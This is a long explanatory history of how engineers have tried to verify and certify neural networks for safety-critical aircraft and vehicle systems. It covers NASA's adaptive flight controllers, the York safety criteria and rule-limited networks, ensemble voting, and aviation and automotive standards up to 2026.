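A limiter is therefore useful only if the aircraft can tolerate every value it lets through. Engineers can check this by simulating the aircraft and its controller, without knowing why the network might fail. They can verify the limiter like any other short program. But a narrow limit could prevent an adaptive network from making the large corrections that a badly damaged aircraft needs.

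### Networks that learn in flight

The pre-trained network could not learn about damage that occurred in flight, so NASA tested adaptive networks on the F-15 in the following decade. In an early design, a second network learned the difference between the derivatives of the undamaged aircraft and those measured in flight. Instead of using these derivatives, a later design calculated control movements from a fixed model of the aircraft, and an adaptive network added a correction whenever the aircraft did not respond as expected.

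Testing before the flight cannot establish how such a network will behave, because its weights will change. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues pointed out in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that certification requires software to behave in service as it did during testing. An adaptive program does so if it starts from the same conditions and receives the same inputs. But a pilot may switch it on or restart it at any point in a flight, and it may then end up with different weights.

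It also has to learn within seconds and remain stable while doing so. A simple case shows why stability is hard to guarantee. Suppose a network has one weight w and returns wx for an input x, while the correct output is x. After each measurement, it updates its weight by

w ← w + K(x − wx)x

where K is now the learning rate. Each update multiplies the difference between w and its correct value of 1 by (1 − Kx²). With K = 0.5 and x = 1, the difference halves every time. With x = 2 it changes sign but never shrinks, and with x = 3 it grows three and a half times at each step. A learning rate that works in gentle flight may thus fail in a violent manoeuvre. Jacklin and colleagues noted that the conditions for stability depend on statistical properties of the inputs that engineers usually do not know in advance.

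Mathematicians can sometimes prove stability with Aleksandr Lyapunov's method, which involves finding a quantity similar to energy that never increases. Such a proof can show that the errors stay within some limit. According to Jacklin and colleagues, however, it does not give the size of the limit or the time needed to reach it, and a pilot with a damaged aircraft needs both to be small.

Good control can interfere with learning, because the commands hardly change in steady flight and the network may start to learn from sensor noise. Engineers can stop the learning or add small movements to keep the data informative, but these remedies are also hard to verify. Jacklin and colleagues advised using learning only where nobody can predict how the aircraft will behave. In other cases, a controller can switch between settings that engineers have calculated and tested beforehand.

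### A confidence measure for the adaptive network

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues developed a program that calculates error bars for the adaptive network during flight. It uses the same Bayesian idea as the Aston project, but recalculates the uncertainty as the weights change. The F-15 network multiplied simple functions of its inputs together and formed a weighted sum of the products, φⱼ(x). If C is the covariance matrix of the weights, uncertainty about them gives the output a variance of

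s² = **φ**(x)ᵀ C **φ**(x)

Suppose there are two products, and the errors in their weights are independent, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. In steady flight the products are 1 and 0.1, so the output's standard deviation, s, is 0.11. In a sharp manoeuvre both products are 1, and s rises to 0.51 because the output now depends more on the second weight, about which the network has learned little.

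The researchers tested the program in a simulated flight at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75, making a canard fail while the pilot moved the stick back and forth. The error bars were narrow before the failure and became much wider just after it. They narrowed again as the pilot made further movements and the network adapted.

A useful monitor should behave this way, but the experiment tested only one simulated failure. Gupta and colleagues did not set an error-bar width at which the controller should stop using the network, so the experiment gives no rates of missed or false alarms. Narrow error bars also show only that the weights have settled, and the aircraft could still be unsafe to fly.

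The researchers also measured how the simulated aircraft handled. They simulated failures by multiplying the canards' movements by factors from −0.5, which reverses them at half strength, to 2. The network clearly reduced the disturbance after the failure when the factor was negative, but made almost no difference when it was 2. The damaged aircraft remained controllable in the simulation, but even with a fully trained network, its pitch response was delayed by 26 milliseconds, compared with 5 for the undamaged aircraft, and its damping ratio was 0.63 instead of 1.1.

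### Applying the methods to camera images

Goodrich's bounds do not transfer to a road-scene classifier, even with unlimited computing power, because there is no table of correct labels to compare its output with. Random sampling has the same problem, because a person would have to label each sample. At ten seconds per region, labeling the 13.8 million tests that Zakrzewski's program might run in less than a second would take about 38,000 hours.

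Training also requires many examples. Mackall and colleagues suggested, as a rule of thumb, dividing the number of weights by the permitted error to get the number of examples needed. For an error of 1%, the larger Aston network would have needed 142,100 labelled regions, but it had 5,832. NASA could generate up to 100,000 examples for a single subnetwork from an existing database.

A computer can also generate road scenes in which every label is known. A proof based on these scenes would depend on their realism, just as a proof about a fuel gauge depends on the tank model. Roads are much harder to model than fuel tanks, and Pomerleau had already found that a network trained on artificial roads often drove poorly on real ones.

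Formal tools can prove the narrower property that an image classifier gives the same label to every image sufficiently close to a given one. Suppose a network takes an image of 24 by 24 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and gives log-odds of 3.89 in favour of a pedestrian, a probability of 98%. If the log-odds cannot change faster than 50 per unit of distance between images, the label is safe within a distance of 3.89/50 = 0.078. Changing all 576 pixels by d moves the image a distance of 24d, so the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.0032 per pixel, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

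Optimisation methods like those of Sidrane and colleagues often prove a larger safe distance, because they do not assume that the network's output changes at its maximum rate everywhere. But the result applies only to images close to the chosen one. It does not show that the original label was right, and it does not cover most of the changes that matter on a road, such as nightfall or a pedestrian turning sideways.

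NASA's controls on data and weights apply to image networks with little change. Developers can record where every image came from, keep the test images separate, and confirm that the vehicle is running the weights they tested. Run-time monitors can also be used with image networks, but they have the weaknesses found in novelty detection and Bayesian error bars.

Limiters need more adaptation, because labels such as "road" and "building" have no intermediate values. A designer can instead limit the vehicle's response to the labels, for example by capping its speed or how sharply it steers. This could reduce the harm from a false detection that makes the car swerve or brake. It would help less if the network never detects a pedestrian, because there would be no command to limit. Even then, a lower speed would give another sensor or the driver more time to react.

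## Safety arguments for neural networks: the work at York

Goodrich could check its fuel network because a table already defined the right answer for every input. Researchers at the University of York studied the more common case, where no such definition exists. In *Safety critical neural networks*, Morgan and Austin (1995) found that engineers had no trusted techniques for using networks in safety-critical systems and no "rigid" way to specify them, meaning one that nobody could misinterpret.

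Morgan and Austin noted that people tend to use neural networks for problems that are hard to define formally. They expected existing verification methods to fail on these problems, so developers might need more complete testing instead. They thought a rigid specification could seem to solve most of the difficulty, because a network is simpler than most software and suitable statistical methods exist, so proving that it met the specification should be relatively easy. The fuel gauges partly support this view.

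Engineers can divide a large program into components, and an assessor can check each one against its own specification. Engineers could not divide a neural network this way because its hidden units usually have no separate functions. NASA's designers later split the F-15 network into subnetworks with fewer inputs, but each subnetwork still could not be divided further.

In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published a review by Paulo Lisboa, *Industrial use of safety-related artificial neural networks*. Zeshan Kurd and Tim Kelly, two computer scientists at York, cited it as an extensive survey of the field. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (2003), they gave medicine, industrial process control and defence as typical areas of use, and wrote that networks had only advisory roles there because nobody had produced a convincing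 safety argument for them.

Questar, which helped doctors diagnose sleep disorders but left the diagnosis to them, fits this description. ALVINN and the F-15 network had more direct control, but only in research vehicles.

### Four criteria and the argument that connects them

Kurd and Kelly objected that most earlier work focused on improving a network's performance and did not explain why the network was safe. They thought the error bars Nabney and colleagues had recommended could help with uncertain outputs, but that this approach still treated the network as a black box, without examining its inner workings.

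A safety argument starts from hazards. To find them, analysts ask how each function of a system could go wrong, often using a list of guide words. For a pedestrian detector, "omission" suggests a missed person, "commission" a false alarm, and "late" a detection that leaves no time to brake. The analysts then have to show what prevents each failure or limits the harm.

Kurd and Kelly drew their argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that connects a main claim to the smaller claims and evidence supporting it. Their main claim was that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in a safety-critical setting. They supported it with four smaller claims, or criteria:

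| Criterion | Failure to exclude | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network has learned the right function, or a safe part of it | A normal input gives a dangerous output because the weights or structure are wrong | Analysis of what individual units and weights do |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable | Further learning makes a previously safe output dangerous | Limits on learning that come from hazard analysis |
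| It tolerates faults in its inputs | An input outside the specified set gives a dangerous output | A check that detects and blocks such inputs |
| It does not create hazardous outputs | The output leaves its safe range for any reason | Output limits or a separate monitor |

The first criterion allows a network to perform only part of the desired function. For example, a network might control an engine only between 60% and 90% of full speed, with conventional software covering the rest. Kurd and Kelly considered this more realistic than proving that a network had learned the whole function.

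The diagram stops at the four criteria and marks each as needing further development, so it is a template that the developers of a particular network would have to complete with evidence. It defines "acceptably safe" as meeting the criteria, without stating how often the network may fail. The safety-case proposal from the Lloyd's Register project would have supplied such a figure, but it relied on the kind of error bars that Kurd and Kelly thought insufficient.

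### Could an image classifier meet the criteria?

Aston's road-scene classifier would probably fail the first criterion. Its labels define the right answer only for the labelled images, and it misclassified 31% of the test regions. Its developers could claim safety for only part of the task, such as finding the road surface in dry, overcast weather. But nobody can describe that part as a set of pixel values, so the vehicle would have no simple way to detect when an image fell outside it.

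Kurd and Kelly also wanted evidence from inside the network, because they did not think it was enough to vary the inputs and observe the outputs. Wright had managed to extract very few rules from his network's 1,400 or so weights. Automatic relevance determination shows which features matter, but not how the network combines them.

The second criterion is easy to meet if the weights are fixed, because the same image then always gets the same label. Meeting it doesn't prove much, though, since a network can make the same mistake every time and a moving camera hardly ever produces the same image twice. The criterion is much harder to meet for a network that learns in operation. The varied images that Pomerleau kept in ALVINN's training set made forgetting less likely but did not rule it out.

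To meet the third criterion, developers must specify which inputs are valid. For a fuel gauge, they can give a range for each sensor. A range check on a camera would accept an image of thick fog, because its pixel values are all valid. A novelty detector could set a boundary instead, but it would miss some unfamiliar images and reject some ordinary ones, as the Oxford group's detector did with jet engines. Kurd and Kelly allowed developers to omit this criterion if the application did not need it, but a road vehicle needs it.

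The fourth criterion suits outputs such as fuel flow, for which engineers can identify dangerous values. Whether an image label is dangerous depends on what it is applied to. The label "road" is correct for a patch of tarmac but could be fatal if applied to a child in a grey coat. A monitor can tell these cases apart only if it has its own information about the scene, for instance from a laser scanner. The safety claim then depends on the whole vehicle, not just the network.

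### A network made of readable rules

Between 2004 and 2007, Kurd and Kelly developed the safety critical artificial neural network (SCANN), a type of network that they hoped could meet the criteria. In *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (2007), they built it from an existing design whose behaviour people can read as a set of fuzzy rules, each of which can apply to a degree between 0 and 1. Hazard analysis sets limits on what the rules may do, and the network can keep learning within those limits.

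Suppose a simple engine controller has this rule: if the compressor speed is about 80%, set the fuel flow to 0.50 kg/s. A neighbouring rule sets it to 0.70 kg/s at about 90%. Each rule applies fully at its own speed and fades to zero at the other's. At 84%, the first rule applies to a degree of 0.6 and the second to a degree of 0.4, so the controller sets the fuel flow to

0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.58 kg/s

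As the engine wears, the controller learns by adjusting the fuel flow in each rule. Before the engine enters service, safety analysts limit the first rule to between 0.45 and 0.55 kg/s and the second to between 0.65 and 0.75 kg/s. If learning would raise the first rule to 0.60, the limit stops it at 0.55. The fuel flow at 84% then becomes 0.61 kg/s.

Whatever the controller learns, the fuel flow at 84% speed must stay between 0.53 and 0.63 kg/s. Between the two speeds, the flow cannot change by more than 0.03 kg/s per percentage point of speed, so learning cannot introduce a sudden jump.

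These limits hold for every setting that learning can reach, whereas Zakrzewski's bounds apply to one finished set of weights. They partly solve the problem with NASA's adaptive networks, whose weights in flight could differ from those engineers had tested. But the limits guarantee only that the fuel flow stays in a range the analysts considered safe. If a worn engine needed 0.60 kg/s at 80% speed, the controller could not supply it, because the first rule cannot go above 0.55.

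Kurd and Kelly also devised a safety life cycle, which sets out when to look for hazards:

1. Experts write down what they know as rules, and analysts check how these could lead to a hazard.
2. Developers convert the rules into a network and train it on data, which can change the rules or add new ones.
3. They extract the rules from the trained network. Analysts check them again, and the developers correct them or train the network further.
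4. The developers put the rules back into the network with limits attached. From then on, including in service, learning can adjust the existing rules but cannot add any.

The process goes from rules to network and back twice, so the York researchers drew it as a W. In 2020 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean also described a W-shaped process for machine learning, adapted from the V-shaped process of conventional engineering.

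### The aero-engine study

Kurd and Kelly (2005), in *Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control*, applied the life cycle to a jet engine. One of the main hazards is surge, a violent pulsation of the airflow that can cut thrust or destroy the engine. Engineers therefore keep a distance, called the surge margin, between the engine's operating conditions and those in which surge begins.

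Kurd and Kelly tested their controller with a simulation tool and an engine model. They reported that it could adapt as the engine deteriorated and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches. The study showed that, at least in simulation, a network with limits can still learn something useful.

However, they could only argue that the limits were right. The argument holds only if the analysts found every important hazard and the model behaves like a real engine, and running more simulations of the same model would not test either assumption.

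In *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, Kurd, Kelly and colleagues later described the drawbacks of fixed limits. In their example, an engine normally keeps a surge margin of at least 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of at most 813°C. If the aircraft needs extra thrust to avoid a collision, a margin of 1% and a temperature of 1,730°C may become acceptable. A controller that kept to the normal limits would protect the engine but might not provide enough thrust to avoid the collision.

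Kurd and colleagues also found it impractical for safety engineers to work out limits for a controller with several inputs. One reason is probably that each combination of input ranges needs its own rule. With three ranges per input, such as low, medium and high, two inputs need 9 rules and five need 243. The 35 features of the Aston classifier would need about 5 × 10¹⁶. A program can use fewer rules by placing them only where there are training examples, but then someone has to decide what should happen for inputs that no rule covers.

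Kurd and colleagues proposed that a program should use a detailed model of the engine to predict the risks, then change the limits during flight. In the collision example, it would allow a smaller surge margin until the danger had passed. The safety of the aircraft would then depend on this program and on how well the model matched an engine that might already be damaged. They acknowledged that the approach relied heavily on the model and that much work remained.

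### Voting among different networks

Other researchers left the networks unrestricted and combined several of them. Amanda and Noel Sharkey at the University of Sheffield studied ways to make the networks in such a group differ, as did Derek Partridge, whose vote among 15 networks Paven had cited. Developers can give the networks different training sets, structures or learning algorithms, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

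If three networks each have an error rate of p and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p² − 2p³

For p = 10%, this is 2.8%. With five networks it falls to 0.9%.

However, some images are harder than others. Suppose that 90% of images are easy and each network mislabels 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each network mislabels 82% of those. Each network still has an overall error rate of 10%. The majority vote is wrong on only 0.1% of the easy images but on 91% of the hard ones, which is worse than a single network. Voting therefore reduces the overall error rate only from 10% to 9.3%.

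In this example, the networks' errors are independent among images of equal difficulty, which is as much difference between networks as anyone could expect. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) pointed out the same problem with backup systems in general, since a hard input is likely to make both the main system and its backup fail.

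Networks that share a training set probably tend to fail on the same images. If the training photographs include no fog, none of the networks learns to handle it. If someone labelled shadows as road, they all learn the mistake. A distant pedestrian may cover too few pixels for any network to recognise. Different structures or starting weights cannot supply the missing information, although a different kind of sensor sometimes can.

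Developers can also change the voting rule so that the vehicle reacts whenever any of the three networks reports a pedestrian. It then misses only the pedestrians that all three miss. With independent errors, this would reduce a 10% miss rate to 0.1%. With the easy and hard images above, the rate would be 5.5%. If each network also raises a false alarm on 2% of images without a pedestrian, independently of the others, the combined rate is 5.9%.

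Kurd and Kelly accepted that combining networks improved test results. But they objected that nobody could analyse the function each network had learned, so the combination was also a black box.

Zhao and colleagues described an alternative that addresses part of this objection. It pairs a main classifier with a safer one that is simple enough for developers to verify formally. The safer classifier takes over whenever the main one has low confidence. But it does not take over when the main classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as can happen on unfamiliar images.

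### Whether to restrict a network for perception

Restricting a network may reduce its accuracy very little, as happened with the Aston classifier without a hidden layer. Kurd and Kelly aimed for assurance comparable to that of conventional software, but warned that too many constraints could remove the advantages of using a network.

That risk is greatest for perception, because developers use networks to interpret images when they cannot write adequate rules. A few rules are easy to write, such as "if a region is high in the frame, smooth and blue, it is probably sky", but a safety argument would need a complete set.

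Setting safe limits on the output is harder still. Suppose the network must always assign at least a 10% probability of an obstacle to any region directly ahead. If the car brakes whenever this probability exceeds the 9% threshold calculated earlier, it will brake on every empty road. With a minimum of 5%, the car can drive, but it can also hit an obstacle that the network has missed. No fixed limit can distinguish an empty road from an occupied one, because making that distinction is the network's task.

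The York researchers suggested that, for image processing, a network could use components such as image filters in place of rules. An assessor could confirm, for example, that a filter responds to vertical edges. But pedestrians and signposts both have vertical edges, so the assessor would still have to find out how the network combines the filters to tell them apart.

The case for restriction is therefore much stronger in control than in perception. An engineer can say how much fuel is too much at a given compressor speed without having seen every engine, but cannot specify which arrangements of pixels are not a person. In a vehicle, it makes more sense to limit speed and steering, which have a clear physical meaning, and rely mainly on statistical evidence for the image classifier.

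### Safety arguments in 2025 and 2026

The problem that Kurd and Kelly described was still open in 2019. Hessami and Sutherland (2019), in *Potential Methods to Enhance Safety within Neural Network Based Systems*, wrote that experts considered it impossible, with the methods of the time, to prove such systems acceptably safe in critical roles. One of the main reasons they gave was that it is hard to show how a network reaches its conclusions. Allsopp, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning*, reported interim work for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on what safety arguments developers could and could not make.

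Newer arguments usually cover much more than the network. Alexander, Ashmore and Banks (2019) published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* with a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. They grouped the objectives under six headings: changes after deployment, training data, required performance, choice of algorithm, software and hardware. They considered these objectives necessary but not sufficient, and planned others for the whole system and for how its parts, including monitors, fit together. The first version was based on theory and had not yet been used in practice. The club's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* now offers a third version.

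Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* for the same defence laboratory. The templates cover both the deployment and the operation of systems with learned components. Like the York diagram, each template provides the structure of an argument, and developers have to supply the evidence.

Zhao and colleagues added a numerical claim to this kind of structure. For an image classifier, the main claim is about the probability of failure on a single image. Evidence from development gives the assessor some initial confidence in a limit on that probability, and failure-free operation then increases that confidence. The assessor does not have to state a complete prior distribution, because the calculation uses the worst case consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

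Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a classifier fails on at most one image in 10,000, and assumes nothing about its failure rate otherwise. In the worst case, the chance that it classifies the next 1,000 images without a failure is 81%. After 10,000 images without a failure, the chance for the following 1,000 rises to 90%. If the assessor had started with only 50% confidence, the figures would be 45% and 88%, so testing can make up for much of the initial doubt.

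The calculation assumes that the images are independent and that the conditions of use stay the same. Neither assumption holds for a camera on a moving car, and Zhao and colleagues listed both among the open challenges. They also limited their method to networks with fixed weights, so it does not cover networks that keep learning in service, which Kurd and Kelly had tried to make safe.

Researchers at York are still trying to make networks easier to analyse. The University of York's *Research papers* for 2025 include one by Woods, Ryan and Alexander on deriving causal explanations from the geometry of ReLU networks, the type of network that Sidrane and colleagues verified for the fuel gauge. Another, by Proma, Hodge and Alexander, is about situation coverage, which measures how many of the situations a system may encounter appear in its tests.

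## Fitting trained networks into aircraft and vehicle rules

The York researchers started from hazards and asked what evidence would make a network acceptably safe. Aircraft software developers have a more prescriptive route. DO-178B, published by the American body RTCA in 1992, lists objectives they must meet. The more serious the effects of a failure, the more objectives apply. Software whose failure could be catastrophic falls under Level A, the strictest of five levels. The standard's successor, DO-178C, appeared in December 2011 with supplements on subjects such as formal methods. The FAA accepts compliance as one way, but not the only way, to gain approval for software.

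The most detailed attempt to apply these objectives to learning systems is *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study that the FAA sponsored but did not adopt as policy. It identifies the objectives that would be hard to meet for a flight controller that adjusts its own parameters in the air. Even within a limited range, each parameter can take infinitely many values, so no set of tests can cover them all. The study excludes networks with fixed weights. Many of the difficulties it found disappear for such networks, but some remain, and image classifiers have a few additional ones.

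### Requirements and traceability

DO-178B has two layers of software requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code from. Assessors trace requirements to code and back through both layers.

A fixed network for measuring fuel can have a good high-level requirement, such as a maximum difference from the look-up table at every permitted input. Using Goodrich's fuel network as an example, Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that operating it raised much the same concerns as operating a conventional gauge, provided that engineers had thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour. They added that the training data had to express everything the network was supposed to do.

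A developer might require a pedestrian detector to "detect at least 95% of pedestrians within 25 metres". Testers can check this, but it doesn't define the correct output for any particular image. If 2% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, a network could miss all of them and still meet the requirement. The developer can add a separate figure for wheelchair users, but must first think to do so.

Low-level requirements are harder still. The developer could use the network's layout and weights as these requirements, since a programmer could write the code from them. The code would then trace perfectly to the low-level requirements, but nobody could explain why a particular weight should be −0.83 and not −0.79. This only moves the gap in traceability to between the weights and the high-level requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that inspection often cannot close this gap, in which case developers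 have to demonstrate that the network behaves as specified.

DO-178C has objectives for parameter data, meaning values that change what a program does without changing its code. A trained network's weights seem to fit this description. Developers must show that the data file is correct and that their verification covers every element in it. These requirements work for an aircraft's fuel capacity, which has one right value in an engineering document. A weight has no right value by itself, because two training runs can produce different sets of weights that work equally well.

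Several other objectives are much easier to meet once the weights are fixed. The middle column of this table summarises what Wilkinson and colleagues found for their adaptive controller, and the last column applies the same objectives to a fixed image classifier:

| Objective | Adaptive controller | Fixed image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The software fits the computer's memory and time limits | The worst case is harder to find because the parameters change | Easy to measure, because every image needs the same calculations |
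| Its behaviour is predictable | Tests cannot cover every state it could learn | The same image always gives the same output |
| The code follows coding standards | Possibly no harder than usual | No harder than usual |
| Each test has a correct expected result | Hard to predict, because the result depends on what the controller has learned | A person has to label each image, and some labels will be wrong |
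| The software copes with abnormal inputs | Hard to write enough tests to expose unintended behaviour | A missing or corrupted image is easy to test, but an unfamiliar scene is not |

A developer can therefore meet the objectives about the program fairly easily, but those about how the network's output relates to the scene in front of the camera remain difficult.

### Why full coverage says so little

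Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B adds decision coverage, which requires every decision to come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a small network decides whether the patch of road ahead is clear. Its inputs are the patch's brightness b and roughness t, both between 0 and 1. It has two hidden units,

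h₁ = max(0, t − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − t)

and it reports an obstacle if 2h₁ + h₂ is greater than 0.5. The testers try it on a bush and on dry tarmac, and it gets both right:

| Scene | b | t | h₁ | h₂ | 2h₁ + h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | Obstacle |
| Dry tarmac | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Clear |
| Side of a smooth grey van | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Clear |

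The program makes three decisions: whether t − b is positive, whether b − t is positive, and whether the total exceeds 0.5. Between them, the bush and tarmac tests make each decision come out both true and false. Because each decision contains only one condition, the two tests also achieve full MC/DC, the strictest coverage requirement in the standard. A vehicle using the network would still drive into the van.

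The van takes the same path through the program as the tarmac, so they cannot be distinguished by measuring which code has run. Suppose retraining changes the weight on h₂ from 1 to 2. The total for the van rises to 0.6, and the network correctly reports an obstacle. The bush and the tarmac still pass, and coverage is still 100%, as it was when the network missed the van.

Coverage is useful for hand-written software because different cases often have different code. If a programmer had written a special rule for vans, the coverage report would show that no test had run it, and someone would add a van to the tests. A network has no separate code for vans, so its coverage report would not reveal the missing test. This is also true of larger networks, because the program usually evaluates all the hidden units in a single loop. With tanh units, the code for the hidden layer has no branches that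 depend on the image.

A stricter measure would count the on/off combinations of the hidden units. In the small example, the two tests cover both combinations that matter, and the van shares one of them with the tarmac. The fuel gauge that Sidrane and colleagues verified has far too many combinations to test one by one.

Wilkinson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for their adaptive controller. They found that structural coverage could not measure how completely tests had covered the possible inputs and learned states, and they called for a measure that could. They also wanted a way to divide the learned states into a manageable number of classes, so that each class could be verified once. They knew of no technique for either. Zakrzewski's grid does something similar for the inputs of a fuel gauge that has few of them, because one calculation limits the error throughout a cell.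 Nobody knows how to group camera images so that the correct label and the network's answer are sure to stay the same within each group.

### Programs that train and programs that check

Under DO-178C, developers may use a software tool to replace or shorten a required step. If nobody checks the tool's output, they must qualify the tool by showing that it gives at least as much confidence as that step. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to tools that could insert an error into critical software.

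The training program produces the weights, so it could insert an error. This hardly matters for a fuel gauge, because a separate program can check the finished weights against the table. The developers then need to qualify only the checking program, as Goodrich was trying to do with its verification tool.

No program can check every possible output of an image classifier, so the training program itself would probably need qualification. Qualification would show only that the program minimises the error function as intended. A faultless training program can still produce a network that misses vans if the training images include none. Nabney and colleagues' comparison of training with compiling fails here because a qualified compiler preserves the meaning of the source code, whereas a training program has to estimate what the network should do between the examples.

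Wilkinson and colleagues expected it to be difficult to qualify tools that generate adaptive code or tools meant to simulate every operating condition, but they saw no need to change the guidance on tool qualification. Their main recommendation was to rely less on testing and more on mathematical analysis, starting with a safety case for the whole system. Mathematical analysis suits a flight controller better than a network that interprets camera images, because no one has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like.

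### Rules for cars

In Britain, the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) published guidelines for developing vehicle software in 1994. They classified failures by how well a driver could still control the car, from "nuisance only" to "uncontrollable", and called for stricter development where failures would leave the driver less control. In 1998 MISRA added rules for writing safer programs in C. A neural network's code can easily follow these rules, because it is short and the weights are a list of constants. The rules prevent errors such as reading past the end of that list, but they don't cover whether the weights make the network perform well.

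ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, appeared in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could avoid it. The ratings determine which of four safety integrity levels, A to D, applies, unless the risk is low enough for ordinary quality management. The standard's software methods resemble those of DO-178B and include tracing requirements to code and measuring statement, branch and MC/DC coverage, so the van example applies here too.

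A pedestrian detector can miss someone in a dark coat even when the camera and computer work and the program evaluates the network correctly. Nothing has malfunctioned in the usual sense, so the miss falls outside ISO 26262, which deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation, even when every part works as designed.

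USCAR, a research body of American carmakers, identified the same obstacles as the aerospace researchers. It noted that learned components often lack precise requirements linked to their operating conditions, and that checking them requires details of the training data and methods as well as the software.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, as a publicly available specification (PAS), which it can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 connects ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components and covers their whole life cycle, including the data. It applies to artificial intelligence in production vehicles generally, so it does not exclude camera networks, but it sets no acceptable error rate for them. The manufacturer has to set a target and argue that it is strict enough.

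### Earlier ideas in later guidance

Several of the safeguards that researchers tried in the 1990s are now common in official guidance, though it is harder to show that the guidance drew on that research.

Control of the training data is the clearest case. The Aston researchers wanted developers to manage data as strictly as source code. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the report of an aerospace industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA, recommended proper management of the data used for development. Daedalean and EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) gives the W-shaped development process a separate stage for data management and a later, independent check of the data and the training. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, called for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and for evidence that it is representative.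 These ideas closely match the Aston guidelines, but the EASA conference paper refers readers only to EASA's own publications and to European law. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because developers learn from experience that the data matters.

NASA's requirements for the F-15 network defined an operating range with limits for altitude and airspeed. In its current guidance, EASA expects a system to perform reliably within a declared "operational domain". But AVSI presented the related term "operational design domain" as a concept from the car industry.

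Monitoring has returned in two forms, run-time monitors and drift detection. AVSI examined monitors that intercept a learned component's bad outputs while it runs. It concluded that a simple arrangement could keep a system safe, provided that the monitor could detect and stop bad behaviour quickly enough. That condition is hard to meet for camera networks, because the monitor would need its own information about the scene. EASA's list of questions for authorities includes how an operator would detect "data drift", a gradual change in the inputs after a system enters service. Bishop's novelty detection had to assess each input as it arrived, whereas a drift monitor can collect evidence over weeks. A system could pass a drift check and still fail on a single foggy image.

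A network's stated confidence in its output gets less attention. Wilkinson and colleagues listed a "confidence tool" among the ways to monitor an adaptive controller, and their bibliography includes a presentation by Gupta, whose group had developed such a tool for NASA. EASA's conference paper covers performance, robustness and generalisation, but does not mention error bars. Average performance is easier to agree on, perhaps because testers can measure it without trusting the network's own estimate.

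Wilkinson and colleagues also provide the best evidence that later researchers knew of some of the earlier work. They described Goodrich's fuel gauge at length, took definitions from Kurd's doctoral thesis at York, and referred readers to Jacklin's work on the difficulties of verifying adaptive systems. This earlier work concerns measurement, control or neural networks in general, not image classification.

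Zakrzewski, who worked out the error bounds for Goodrich, was also a member of the AVSI project. EUROCAE's web page *WG-114* lists him as secretary of that European committee on artificial intelligence. Someone with direct experience of the early work is therefore helping to write the new rules, though the page does not show which parts of the text come from him.

### Aviation guidance in late 2026

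EASA has gone furthest towards binding rules. In its classification, Level 1 AI systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026 EASA still described the specifications as a proposal.

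Alongside the rules, EASA publishes a concept paper with technical guidance. In June 2026 it released a draft third issue, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

The guidance sets objectives, but developers largely have to choose how to meet them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observed that no regulatory guidelines yet covered the tools and methods. It singled out the difficulty of tracing a system's operating conditions to the conditions defined for a network, and then to the network itself. This is the same traceability problem as before, but with operating conditions instead of requirements. EASA has funded research on it, including a two-year project on whether a dataset is complete and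 representative and how to handle rare cases.

The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. The committee first reviewed how far existing standards fit machine learning, in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). In August 2025 the two organisations aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but by autumn 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including example uses, should follow by mid-2027.

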